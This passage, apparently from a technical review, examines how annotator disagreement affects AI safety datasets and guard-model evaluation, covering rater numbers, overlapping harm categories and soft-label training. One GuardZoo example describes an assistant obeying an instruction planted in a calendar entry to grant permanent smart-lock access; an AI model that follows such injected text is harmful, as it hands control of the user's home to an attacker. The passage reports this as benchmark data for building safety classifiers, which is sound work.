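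WildGuard's label did worse than chance, partly because of how the test works. The label counts as 0 or 1, so when the rating is 50, it is off by 0.5 either way. A guard model can therefore make sensible decisions about what to allow and block and still score badly. But random guessing is also a weak baseline, because answering 50 every time has an expected error no larger than that of random guesses spread evenly over the scale, whatever the ratings are.

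Giving GPT-4.1 a rater's own ratings instead of the averages reduced its error from 0.254 to 0.196, or about six points on the original scale. Part of this gain may come from learning how the rater uses the scale. If two people rank every request identically but one always scores 20 points higher, a model can learn that difference without learning anything about their values. Replacing a summary based on the averages with a written summary of the rater's own values produced about half as large a gain. *PluriHarms* attributes the difference to information the summaries miss, which could include how the rater uses the scale.

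*Beyond Demographics* (2025) also found that models usually predict a person's ratings better from examples of that person's behaviour than from demographic traits. Some of this gain could reflect a rater's tendency to score high or low overall, rather than their judgement of particular requests. To separate the two, researchers could add each rater's average deviation to a general prediction and measure how much personal examples improve on it.

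### How many raters a boundary case needs

With 100 ratings per request, researchers can estimate fairly well how divided people are. With the usual three to five, even the majority is unreliable for boundary cases. If a proportion $p$ of people would call an item unsafe, and its builders draw an odd number $k$ of raters at random, the probability that the majority says "safe" is

$$P(\text{majority safe}) = \sum_{i=0}^{(k-1)/2} \binom{k}{i} p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

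The table gives this probability for three values of $p$.

| Raters | 52% would say "unsafe" | 60% would say "unsafe" | 95% would say "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 35% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 46% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 42% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 101 | 34% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Going from three raters to five barely helps with the 60% item. Two separate panels of five would still give it different gold labels 43% of the time. About a hundred raters are enough to identify the majority for this item, but they would often get it wrong if the true share were 52%. Which side wins such a close vote also matters less, and a soft label describes the item better. For the 60% item, a soft label from five raters has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points from 100 raters.

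### More items or more raters

A team that can pay for 1,000 ratings could collect one for each of 1,000 items or 100 for each of 10 items. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, compared such choices by simulation. The researchers fitted statistical distributions to datasets that included DICES and a large collection of social media comments rated for toxicity. They used these distributions to generate human ratings and the answers of two models, one matching the human distribution and the other slightly worse. They then looked for the smallest number of ratings at which a significance test would reliably detect the difference between the models.

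The best number of raters per item depended on the metric. For accuracy against the majority vote, DICES needed 1,000 ratings, with one rater per conversation. For total variation, which compares how often the model and the raters choose each category, it needed only 500 ratings, with 80 raters per conversation. The toxicity data needed 2,500 ratings with one rater per comment for accuracy, and 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per comment for total variation. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty conclude that one to five raters are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough with the right metric and allocation.

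At 80 raters each, 500 ratings cover only six conversations. That may be enough to detect a simulated model that is worse everywhere, but real guard models can fail on one kind of harm and do well on others, and six conversations can't cover a full taxonomy of harms. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test their recommendations on newly collected ratings.

The required budget also depends on how different the two models are, and the figures above are for a fairly large simulated difference. For graded ratings, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that a test of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, with mean absolute error as the metric. Comparison with the figures above is limited because the two simulations made the second model worse in different ways.

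The earlier *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It found that, for a fixed budget, rating more items once gave more stable results than rating half as many items twice. The two findings may be compatible. For the smallest difference that *Forest vs Tree* simulated, results on total variation got worse as the number of raters rose to about ten, and improved only after that. A second rater might therefore be a poor use of the budget even where a hundred raters would be a good one.

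### When the same people rate many items

These simulations treat every rating as independent, as though a new person had supplied each one. In practice, a strict rater is strict about many items, and adding items doesn't average that strictness away. Suppose $K$ people each rate the same $N$ items. Their personal averages have a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, and the remaining variation in single ratings has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The variance that the raters contribute to the overall average is

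$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $N$ grows. With $\sigma_r$ at 10 points and $\sigma_e$ at 20, five people rating 1,000 items give a standard error of 4.5 points. A hundred people rating 50 items produce the same number of ratings but reduce the standard error to 1.0 point, although results from the smaller set generalize less well to other items.

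Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how this dependence affects model comparisons. They resampled DICES either by drawing raters separately for each conversation or by drawing them once and keeping each person's answers together. With mean absolute error as the metric, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 under the first method to 100 under the second, while the minimum budget stayed at 1,000 ratings. When they made the simulated difference between the models smaller and used accuracy as the metric, the first method required 25,000 ratings, and even 50,000 weren't enough for the second.

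In the toxicity data, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. Keeping the batches together raised the budget for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500, but one rater per comment was still the best choice. For mean absolute error, the budget doubled to 1,000 ratings and the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20. The results for mean absolute error are less certain because most comments have only about five real ratings, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same few people.

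Both approaches assign every item the same number of raters, which wastes ratings on clear cases. Zhang and Çöltekin recommend more raters for controversial items, but their models predicted disagreement from the text with correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.45. The first few votes can help identify these items. If builders start with five raters and add more whenever the five disagree, they will miss only 9% of items on which people split 60 to 40, compared with 28% if they start with three. Some of the added ratings will be unnecessary, since five raters will also disagree on about 23% of items that 95% of people consider unsafe.

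## BeaverTails: what happens when harm categories overlap

PluriHarms raters scored how harmful each request was but didn't have to name the harm. Raters for many safety datasets do both, and naming the harm causes separate disagreements because one text can be harmful in several ways. BeaverTails, the dataset on which Oesterling and colleagues measured disagreement between language models, is an early example of a multi-label scheme, in which one text can be assigned several harm categories.

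### Fourteen categories and one verdict

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected provocative questions that people had written to test chatbots. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model that often complied with harmful requests, answer each question several times. Annotators then checked each question-answer pair against 14 harm categories: hate speech, discrimination, violence and abetting crime, financial and property crime, privacy violation, drugs and weapons, non-violent unethical behaviour, sexual content, controversial topics, misinformation about ethics, law or safety, terrorism and organised crime, self-harm, animal abuse, and child abuse.

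A pair is "safe" only if it neither causes nor promotes harm in any of the 14. A single ticked category makes it "unsafe".

The larger version of the dataset has 99,734 different pairs, with an average of 3.34 annotations each. Annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time. Since 55% of the labels were "unsafe", chance agreement is about 51%, which puts kappa at roughly 0.63, slightly below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67. Ji, Liu and colleagues give no agreement figures for individual categories.

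The annotators' manual makes some overlap unavoidable. It lists money laundering under both financial crime and organised crime, and rape under both violence and sexual content. The violence category also covers help with crimes that involve no force, so it often appears alongside "non-violent unethical behaviour". The hate speech and discrimination categories have a correlation of 0.408.

### What a single label discards

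*PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor with 19 categories, built by many of the same researchers. In one of its examples, a user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. The chatbot suggests paying through an intermediary and having the official sign a non-disclosure agreement. The answer carries three labels: privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime.

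A single-label scheme would force the annotator to choose one category. White-collar crime is probably the best choice, because its definition mentions bribery. But a researcher looking for examples of economic crime would then miss this answer, and a classifier trained on the label would learn that it is not an economic crime.

The forced choice can also make annotators appear to disagree when they don't. Three annotators might all believe that all three categories apply, but if each chooses a different one, their labels will show no agreement.

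*ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of records of AI agents' actions, gives each unsafe record one primary label for the source of the risk, one for how the agent failed and one for the resulting harm. Three graduate students independently labelled 50 records. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and the same for the resulting harm. They matched only 67.3% of the time for how the agent failed, where the categories are closer in meaning. The best model scored 16.5% on how the agent failed, so unclear boundaries explain only part of its poor result.

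### Agreeing on harm but not on which harm

Annotators can agree that an item is harmful without agreeing on its category. Suppose two people label 1,000 items and agree on which 500 are unsafe. Both put 40 cases of fraud under economic crime. The first also puts 60 cases of bribery there, while the second labels those white-collar crime.

Suppose a guard model copies the second annotator exactly, and researchers test it against the first annotator's labels. Its F1 for safe versus unsafe is 1. For economic crime, its precision is also 1, but it finds only 40 of the 100 cases, so recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.57. For white-collar crime, all 60 of its flags count as errors.

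Real datasets show milder versions of this. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), agreement was higher on safe versus unsafe (Cohen's kappa of 0.88) than on the harm category (0.81). By category, kappa ranged from 0.89 for adult content to 0.72 for harassment, which overlaps with bullying and harming others.

*SalamahBench* (2026), another Arabic benchmark, is at most a weak counterexample. Two annotators disagreed about whether a prompt was harmful in 28 of 500 cases, and about its category in 17 of the 291 cases where the category question applied, which is nearly the same rate. But they only had to accept or reject a category that the builders had proposed. People who would have chosen different categories from a list may both accept a reasonable suggestion, so this result is poor evidence of how clear the boundaries are.

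Classifiers show the same difference. Ji, Hong and colleagues trained one that correctly labeled items as safe or unsafe 93% of the time but predicted the exact set of categories only 71.3% of the time. If the second figure includes safe items, which have no categories to get wrong, the classifier predicted the exact set for only about half of the unsafe items.

Exact matching is a harsh test because missing one of three categories counts as a complete failure. *Aegis2.0* (2025) is more lenient on a test set whose items can have several gold categories. It groups similar categories into broad themes and counts a prediction as correct if it falls within the right theme. This is sensible when categories overlap, but a high score doesn't show that the classifier can distinguish between categories within a theme.

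The choice of category matters whenever an operator treats categories differently. The BeaverTails manual puts marijuana under drugs but allows the "controversial topics" label for some questions about marijuana law. If an operator blocks drug content and permits political debate, the annotator's choice of label decides whether a user can read the answer. The safe-or-unsafe score wouldn't reveal the problem, because the dataset marks the question-answer pair "unsafe" under either category.

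### The cost of "any category makes it unsafe"

Each additional category gives an annotator or classifier another chance to flag a safe item by mistake. If it wrongly flags safe items at a rate of $q$ in each of $k$ categories, and the errors are independent, the share of safe items it calls unsafe is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

If each category wrongly flags 4% of safe items ($q$ = 4%), five categories together wrongly flag 18% and 14 categories flag 44%. Testing any one category would show only the 4% rate.

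In practice, errors in different categories are unlikely to be independent. An innocent question about killing a computer process might trigger both "violence" and "terrorism", but it counts as only one wrongly flagged item. The table shows how much this overlap reduces the number of wrongly flagged items. In the middle row, 2% of safe items trigger every category and the remaining errors are independent.

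| Errors across categories | 5 categories | 14 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 18% | 44% |
| Half of each category's errors on the same items | 12% | 27% |
| All on the same items | 4% | 4% |

The published agreement rate between BeaverTails annotators is 82%, too high for the worst case, in which they made independent errors at 4% per category. Two annotators would then have agreed on at most about 61% of question-answer pairs, given how many they labelled safe. Their errors must therefore have been rarer or more correlated. The correlation of 0.408 between hate speech and discrimination doesn't show which, because it was calculated from all the labels, not just the mistaken ones.

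Majority voting can remove many false flags, but how many depends on whether annotators vote on the overall label or on each category. Suppose three annotators each have a 4% chance of wrongly flagging a safe item in each of 14 categories, and all errors are independent. If each annotator labels the item unsafe when they flag any category, and the majority label wins, they still wrongly flag 40% of safe items. If they instead vote on each category separately, and the item is unsafe when any category wins a majority, they wrongly flag only 6%.

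However, voting by category can label an answer "safe" even when every annotator flags it. If three annotators flag the bribery answer but each ticks a different category, no category gets two votes. *MetaHarm* (2025), a set of YouTube videos labelled by experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo, labels a video harmful if most of the three consider it so, but assigns a harm category only if they also agree on one.

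The rule has an advantage when an item is harmful in several ways. An annotator who overlooks each applicable category 20% of the time will miss one in five items with a single harm, but fewer than one in a hundred items with three, again assuming independent errors. An operator could reduce false flags by requiring at least two categories, but this would let through items that are seriously harmful in only one way. Ji, Liu and colleagues found that pairs flagged in several categories were not necessarily less safe than pairs flagged in one.

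### GuardZoo: merging nine datasets

Datasets are also hard to compare because each has its own list of categories. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found at least ten non-equivalent schemes. It mapped them onto six categories and describes the mapping as "a documented judgment, not a measurement".

Mo and colleagues faced the same problem in 2026 when they built GuardZoo, a benchmark of labelled conversations, from nine datasets including BeaverTails. They first combined categories with similar meanings. For example, they joined "violence and physical harm" from WildGuardMix, another safety dataset, with the BeaverTails category for violence and abetting. This left 19 categories. They then merged some that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, which left 15. The final list puts physical harm, weapons and drugs in one category and has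 no separate category for financial crime.

Mo and colleagues had the whole collection relabelled because they could not carry over the source datasets' labels directly. Each dataset followed its own policy, some recorded only safe or unsafe, and even categories with similar names covered different things. Under a direct mapping, a BeaverTails answer that helps someone commit a non-violent crime could end up labelled as physical harm.

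The three language models agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 of the 32,460 conversations, or 62%. If all three called a conversation unsafe but differed on one category, it counted as a disagreement. The models therefore probably agreed less often on unsafe conversations than on safe ones, which the overall figure doesn't show. The final labels mark 16,037 conversations as safe. If the models had agreed on 90% of those, they would have agreed on only about 35% of the unsafe ones.

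Merging categories automatically raises agreement, because an annotator who chose hate speech and another who chose discrimination for the same text now count as agreeing, but it also loses detail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) count about 27,100 hate speech labels and 24,000 discrimination labels in BeaverTails in *HoloAegis*. If the correlation of 0.408 holds for that version of the data, about half of the items labelled as discrimination are not labelled as hate speech, and a merged label can't distinguish them from hate speech.

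Merging did not remove the need for multiple labels either. In GuardZoo, 35% of the unsafe conversations still have two or more categories. In one, a user asks an AI assistant for the details of a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the assistant obeys. The gold labels are agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour.

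Mo and colleagues also used GuardZoo to test guard models. They calculated F1 for each category, using only the unsafe conversations, and averaged the results.

| Guard model | F1 for "unsafe" | Average F1 by category |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B, as released | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, as released | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B, trained on GuardZoo | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, trained on GuardZoo | 0.91 | 0.71 |

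The released models had very low category scores mostly because they had not been trained on GuardZoo's list of categories. Training on the new labels fixed much of this, but a gap of about 20 points remained. Disputed category labels may explain some of that gap, but rare categories and ordinary classification errors would also lower the average.

### When response labels score prompts

Datasets also differ in what their labels describe. BeaverTails labels the question and answer as a pair, so a dangerous question followed by a refusal is labeled "safe". A guard model that screens users' questions classifies them before any answer exists. If researchers score it against BeaverTails labels, correctly flagging such a question counts as a false positive.

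*CourtGuard* (2026) reports on a subset of BeaverTails items whose labels changed under a different safety policy. Most of the changes came from the difference between labeling a question alone and labeling a question-answer pair, or from mismatched categories.

A classifier that sees only the question can't score perfectly on such labels. Every question in the smaller version of BeaverTails has at least three answers, and the classifier must give them all the same verdict. Whenever one answer is safe and another is unsafe, it gets at least one wrong.

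Even so, such classifiers can appear to do well. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.834 on BeaverTails for a classifier given only the questions. But if 55% of the test items were unsafe, as in the larger version of the dataset, a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.71.

Li, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of the mismatch by applying their method first to the questions and then to the answers, using the same labels both times. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one.

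| Type of harm | AUC from questions | AUC from answers |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal acts | 0.798 | 0.834 |
| Violence and harm | 0.895 | 0.921 |
| Hate and harassment | 0.885 | 0.890 |
| Sexual content | 0.960 | 0.951 |

The average gain from using answers was only 0.015. Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is a minor reason for their method's weak overall AUC of 0.77 on BeaverTails, and that the variety of harms in the dataset matters more. But their comparison doesn't show how many questions have an unsuitable label. The gain may also be small because Alpaca-7B, which generated the answers, often complied, so a harmful question was usually a good sign of a harmful answer.

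The mismatch is much larger with chatbots that usually refuse, so their response labels are a worse guide to which prompts are harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) studied 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models. At least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Guard models trained on labels for the whole interaction reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.885 (a perfect classifier scores 1) when they saw the response, but only 0.05 to 0.51 when they saw the prompt alone. One language model assigned all the labels, so the exact figures depend on its judgement, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be a labelling artefact.

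### Whether multi-label schemes reduce disagreement

In the early weeks of the BeaverTails project, annotators judged whether a question-answer pair was safe and ranked competing answers in a single step. They disagreed with the researchers about issues such as whether a factually wrong answer could be harmless and how a chatbot should discuss gun control. Ji, Liu and colleagues moved the ranking to a separate stage and split the safety decision into 14 questions. Agreement then rose by about 15%.

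This agreement was between the annotators and the research team, so it shows that the annotators had learned to apply the team's standard. The separate questions probably helped, since they told annotators what to look for, but nobody tested their effect in isolation. The researchers also rejected every batch in the first two weeks and discussed the annotators' questions almost daily for part of the project.

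In the successor dataset, Ji, Hong and colleagues found that finer categories tended to overlap more, and that annotators still labelled pairs inconsistently. Economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55. The manual lets annotators leave out categories in which the harm is much less serious, so two people who see the same harms can choose different categories. The manual's worked example uses a category, "negative pessimism", that isn't among the dataset's 19.

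Pairwise agreement among the groups that checked that dataset, including GPT-4, was 82% to 88%. But annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels before giving their own, which could have raised agreement without making the boundaries any clearer.

A direct test would have the same annotators label the same items under both kinds of scheme, and none of these projects did that. On the available evidence, multi-label schemes mainly record disagreement better. They remove the artificial disagreement that arises when people who see the same harms must each pick one, but they don't settle whether a text is harmful at all, and they give annotators more decisions to disagree on. They can also show partial agreement. If one annotator labels the bribery answer as economic crime and white-collar crime, and another labels it as white-collar crime and privacy violation, an exact-match measure counts this as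 complete disagreement. The full labels show that both consider the answer harmful and both chose white-collar crime.

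## Learning With Disagreements: training classifiers on every vote

Builders of guard models often reduce the annotators' votes to one verdict before training. *Aegis2.0*, for example, labels each chatbot response "safe" or "unsafe" by a majority vote of three language models. Other researchers train on all the votes, and a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements has compared ways to do this. How much training on every vote can help depends on how disputed labels cause errors.

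### Random mistakes and disputed boundaries

A classifier trained on many examples learns roughly how often each kind of text is labeled "unsafe". If that share is above a threshold, usually 0.5, the classifier flags the text.

Suppose annotators slip at random, so that a fraction $e$ of all labels flip, whatever the text says. If a share $q$ of the labels for some kind of text would otherwise be "unsafe", the share becomes

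$$q' = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

When 10% of labels are flipped, the share of "unsafe" labels falls from 1 to 0.9 for clearly unsafe texts and rises from 0 to 0.1 for clearly safe ones. Texts at 0.5 stay at 0.5. Given enough data, the classifier therefore learns the same boundary but is less confident on either side of it.

Disagreement over a boundary is different because each annotator tends to label similar texts the same way. Suppose three annotators all read "enable" broadly and label every question about hiding self-harm "unsafe". A classifier trained on their labels will assign such questions a probability of being unsafe close to 1, and more labels from the same people will only push it closer. Three annotators who read the word more narrowly would have labeled the same questions "safe".

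In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of the dialect label each one for sexism. They trained two small Arabic language models on the labels and prompted GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger model, with the annotators' definition of sexism. On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra's average F1 over the two classes was 0.80 and the better small model's was 0.77, but they made opposite kinds of mistakes. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms. It wrongly flagged 89 comments that both small models passed, and 35 of these were religious advice or rules about modesty, such as a comment that the hijab is an obligation. The annotators mostly didn't consider such comments sexist, and the small models had learned this from their labels.

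If a different panel labels each text, the panels' leanings partly cancel out, but majority voting still exaggerates the majority view. If 60% of people would call a kind of text unsafe, more than 60% of the panels will. Small panels also give opposite labels to nearly identical texts. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that these conflicting labels add noise to the training data even when every annotator is perfectly consistent.

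### Soft labels and cross-entropy

Soft-label training replaces the majority's verdict with the share of votes. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, needs no change to allow this. For one item it is

$$L = -\left[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $p$ is the classifier's predicted probability of "unsafe" and $q$ is the target. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the average of $L$ over all items, and for a single item $L$ is smallest when $p = q$.

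If 6 of 10 annotators call an item unsafe, the majority label sets $q$ to 1. The loss is then 0.05 for a prediction of 0.95 and 0.51 for a prediction of 0.6, so training pushes the prediction towards 1. The soft label sets $q$ to 0.6, which raises the loss to 1.23 for a prediction of 0.95 but only to 0.67 for a prediction of 0.6, so training pushes the prediction towards 0.6.

A team could get much the same result by training on one randomly chosen annotator's vote per item. That vote is "unsafe" 60% of the time, and because $L$ is linear in $q$, the average loss over many similar items is the same as with the soft label. Single votes vary more, so the classifier needs more items to learn the 60% share. Soft labels should therefore help most when the alternative is a collapsed vote, or when data are scarce.

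The gain should also show up mainly in the classifier's probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags an item whether it predicts 0.6 or 0.99, so accuracy against majority labels may hardly change.

### Toxicity scores against individual raters

A classifier can match majority labels closely and still contradict many of the people who voted. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested a popular toxicity model on a public collection of 1.8 million online comments, each rated by four to ten people. Its AUC was 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against the raters' individual opinions. A perfect predictor of the majority label would have reached only 0.734 against those opinions.

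A model that ranked comments by vote share could have a higher AUC than the perfect predictor, which gives only yes-or-no answers. The perfect predictor's recall of 0.49 is more informative than its AUC, because it implies that about half of the "toxic" votes were on comments that the majority called non-toxic.

Gordon and colleagues tried to remove careless answers before making this comparison. Their data included about 100,000 repeat ratings, which show how often people contradict themselves. For a comment that six of ten people called toxic, they attribute about 18% of the votes to such inconsistency, which leaves 54% for toxic and 28% for not toxic. Without this correction, the perfect predictor's AUC would have been 0.697, so inconsistency explains only a small part of why the AUC falls short of 1.

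*Dealing with Disagreements* trains a classifier to predict each annotator's labels separately. A shared network processes the text and feeds a separate output, or head, for each annotator. Each head learns only from its own annotator's labels, while the shared network learns from everyone's. To get one verdict, the system takes a majority vote of the heads.

On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators, this design predicted the majority label with an F1 of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for a classifier trained on majority labels. Precision rose by almost 10 points and recall fell by almost 9, so part of the gain may come from flagging fewer posts. Eighteen separate classifiers scored only 53.5, since each was trained on one person's labels. On a set of emotion labels from 82 annotators, where some heads had no positive examples, the shared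 design beat the majority baseline for only two of six emotions. When only the 53 most active annotators were included, it beat the baseline for four.

### The shared tasks of 2023 and 2025

In a shared task, organisers release data and teams compete to predict the hidden labels of a test set. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 edition of Learning With Disagreements, which used four datasets of abusive or offensive language. Teams had to predict the share of annotators who chose each label. They were scored mainly on cross-entropy, where lower is better, and secondarily on F1 against the majority label.

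| Dataset | Items | Annotators per item | Full agreement | Best cross-entropy | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit: hate speech in tweets | 1,120 | 6 | 69% | 0.235 | 2.715 |
| ArMIS: sexism in Arabic tweets | 943 | 3 | 65% | 0.469 | 8.908 |
| ConvAbuse: abuse of chatbots | 4,050 | 2–8 | 86% | 0.185 | 3.484 |
| MD-Agreement: offensive tweets | 10,753 | 5 | 42% | 0.472 | 7.385 |

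The baseline is easy to beat because it predicts the most common label with complete certainty, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes almost without limit. Predicting 0.5 for every item would score 0.69 on any of these datasets. Scores can't be compared between datasets, because even a perfect prediction can't score below the entropy of the votes, which is higher when annotators disagree more.

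About 30 teams took part. The two highest-ranked teams, Duxy and chencheng498, both trained on soft labels, but so did some of the lowest-ranked. One team that ignored disagreement in training ranked 13th on F1 and six places lower on cross-entropy. This drop is consistent with soft labels mainly improving probabilities, but the teams also differed in their models and settings, and none of the top seven published a full description. The competition therefore can't isolate the effect of soft labels. Leonardelli and colleagues also found that, on items where the votes were nearly even, the hard labels from the 14 best systems were wrong 46% of the time.

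The third edition, reported by Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, contained no safety data. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers dropped cross-entropy because earlier work had found that it ranks some predictions counterintuitively. For the irony and inference data they used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares for each label. If 60% of annotators say yes and the model predicts 100%, the distance is 0.4 for "yes" plus 0.4 for "no", or 0.8. For rating scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the ratings are.

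A second task asked teams to predict each annotator's answer. The winner of both tasks, Opt-ICL, first trained a language model on more than 40 datasets with substantial disagreement and then fine-tuned it on each competition dataset. Each prompt contained as many of the annotator's earlier answers as would fit. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the runner-up, which used ten earlier answers per annotator. The top three teams all predicted individual answers first and then added them up to get the soft label.

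Past answers helped Opt-ICL a lot, while demographic traits made almost no difference. Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) had similarly found in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* that demographics may add little to what survey answers already reveal about toxicity ratings.

The advantage over always predicting the most common answer was sometimes small. On irony, Opt-ICL mispredicted 28.9% of individual answers, compared with 31.6% for that baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline. Every annotator in the test sets had also appeared in the training data. A deployed filter serves people who have never labelled anything, so these results may overstate how well it could perform.

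### Soft labels, separate heads and majority votes compared

Three experiments from 2026 offer cleaner comparisons because each kept the same underlying model and changed the training target. All three used social media text, so they are indirect evidence about guard models for chatbots.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the same three methods on their Arabic comments. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with soft labels on 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram. Five annotators had rated each comment as mild, moderate or severe, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments.

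| Measure | Majority label | Soft label | One head per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain: accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| HateXplain: accuracy, disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| HateXplain: confidence in boundary errors | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |
| Arabic sexism: average F1 | 0.751 | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| Arabic sexism: Manhattan distance to votes | 0.508 | 0.486 | 0.470 |
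| Instagram severity: average F1 | 0.685 | 0.696 | not tested |
| Instagram severity: Brier score against votes | 0.294 | 0.155 | not tested |

The last row shows the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between predicted and observed shares. As with the Manhattan distance, a lower score is better.

Scores against majority labels hardly changed in any of the three, as the argument about the 0.5 threshold predicts. The classifiers' probabilities moved closer to the votes on Instagram and, less clearly, in the Arabic data. HateXplain's confidence figures cover only errors on posts where annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive". Lower confidence in wrong answers is welcome, but it improves calibration only if the classifier stays confident when it is right, and the figures don't include correct answers.

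On disputed posts, a new panel of three would often reverse the "correct" answer, so no training method could be expected to match the 80% accuracy on posts with full agreement. Muhumuza and colleagues nevertheless interpret the low accuracy on disputed posts as a failure of all three methods. The poor result for separate heads is a more specific problem, since some of the 106 heads had only about 50 training posts each and the final prediction averaged all of them, which can obscure what individual heads had learned.

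### Calibration against vote shares

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies they are supposed to describe. Researchers usually check this against majority labels. If annotators split 60–40 on an item, a predicted probability of 1 for the majority label is perfect by that standard but overconfident by 40 points when compared with the vote shares.

Bisharat and colleagues tested how much of the improvement on Instagram required retraining. They started with the model trained on majority labels and adjusted its output in steps. The Brier score can't reach zero, because five votes are only a sample of what annotators would say. In a simulation, the lowest achievable score was 0.069.

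| Step | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Scores divided by one fitted number | 0.182 | 50% |
| Richer adjustment, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Richer adjustment, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Retrained on vote shares, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |

Temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a single number, produced half of the possible improvement. It makes an overconfident model less extreme and needs no information about disagreement. Retraining on every vote added only three percentage points at the end. Fitting the richer adjustment to one vote per comment worked almost as well as fitting it to all five, with a Brier score of 0.146 either way. This supports the argument that, with enough items, single random votes carry the same information on average as soft labels.

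The pattern held only partly on ConvAbuse, scored for five levels of severity. Temperature scaling achieved 27% of the possible improvement, and retraining raised this to 32%. The adjustment fitted to vote shares did slightly worse than temperature scaling, at 22%.

An adjustment of this kind applies one rule to every prediction, so it can't correct a boundary that the labels put in the wrong place for one kind of text. If a classifier gives the same score to a bomb-making request and a question about hiding self-harm, their adjusted scores will also be the same, whereas retraining can separate them. On Instagram, the adjusted and retrained models had similar Brier scores but differed on the most likely severity for 19% of comments. They differed on whether a comment was "severe" for only 2%, and retraining brought no benefit on comments whose majority label was "severe".

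Soft labels can also make a classifier underconfident on clear cases. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on disputed comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six. The Instagram models also had their worst Brier scores on unanimous comments. A filter with a high threshold might therefore let through a plainly dangerous request that scores 0.8 instead of 0.99.

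Neither study found a reliable way to predict which comments people would dispute. In the Arabic data, the best AUC was 0.67, compared with about 0.6 for a simple model based on word counts. On Instagram it was 0.54, barely better than chance. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had reported better results on Gab, where disagreement among the heads tracked disagreement among the annotators more closely than ordinary confidence scores did. The data may explain some of the difference. Gab has many harmless posts that both people and models easily agree on, while the Instagram analysis included only comments that most annotators had already called bullying.

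### Few votes and careless votes

One objection is that three or five votes make a poor estimate of what people think. In training, much of the error averages out over similar items, as the result with one vote per Instagram comment suggests. The error matters more in testing, where a noisy soft label serves as the correct answer for an individual item.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) deals with this by smoothing. It scored classifiers of anti-immigrant speech on TikTok against items with three to six votes each, and replaced the raw share with

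$$q = \frac{k+1}{N+2}$$

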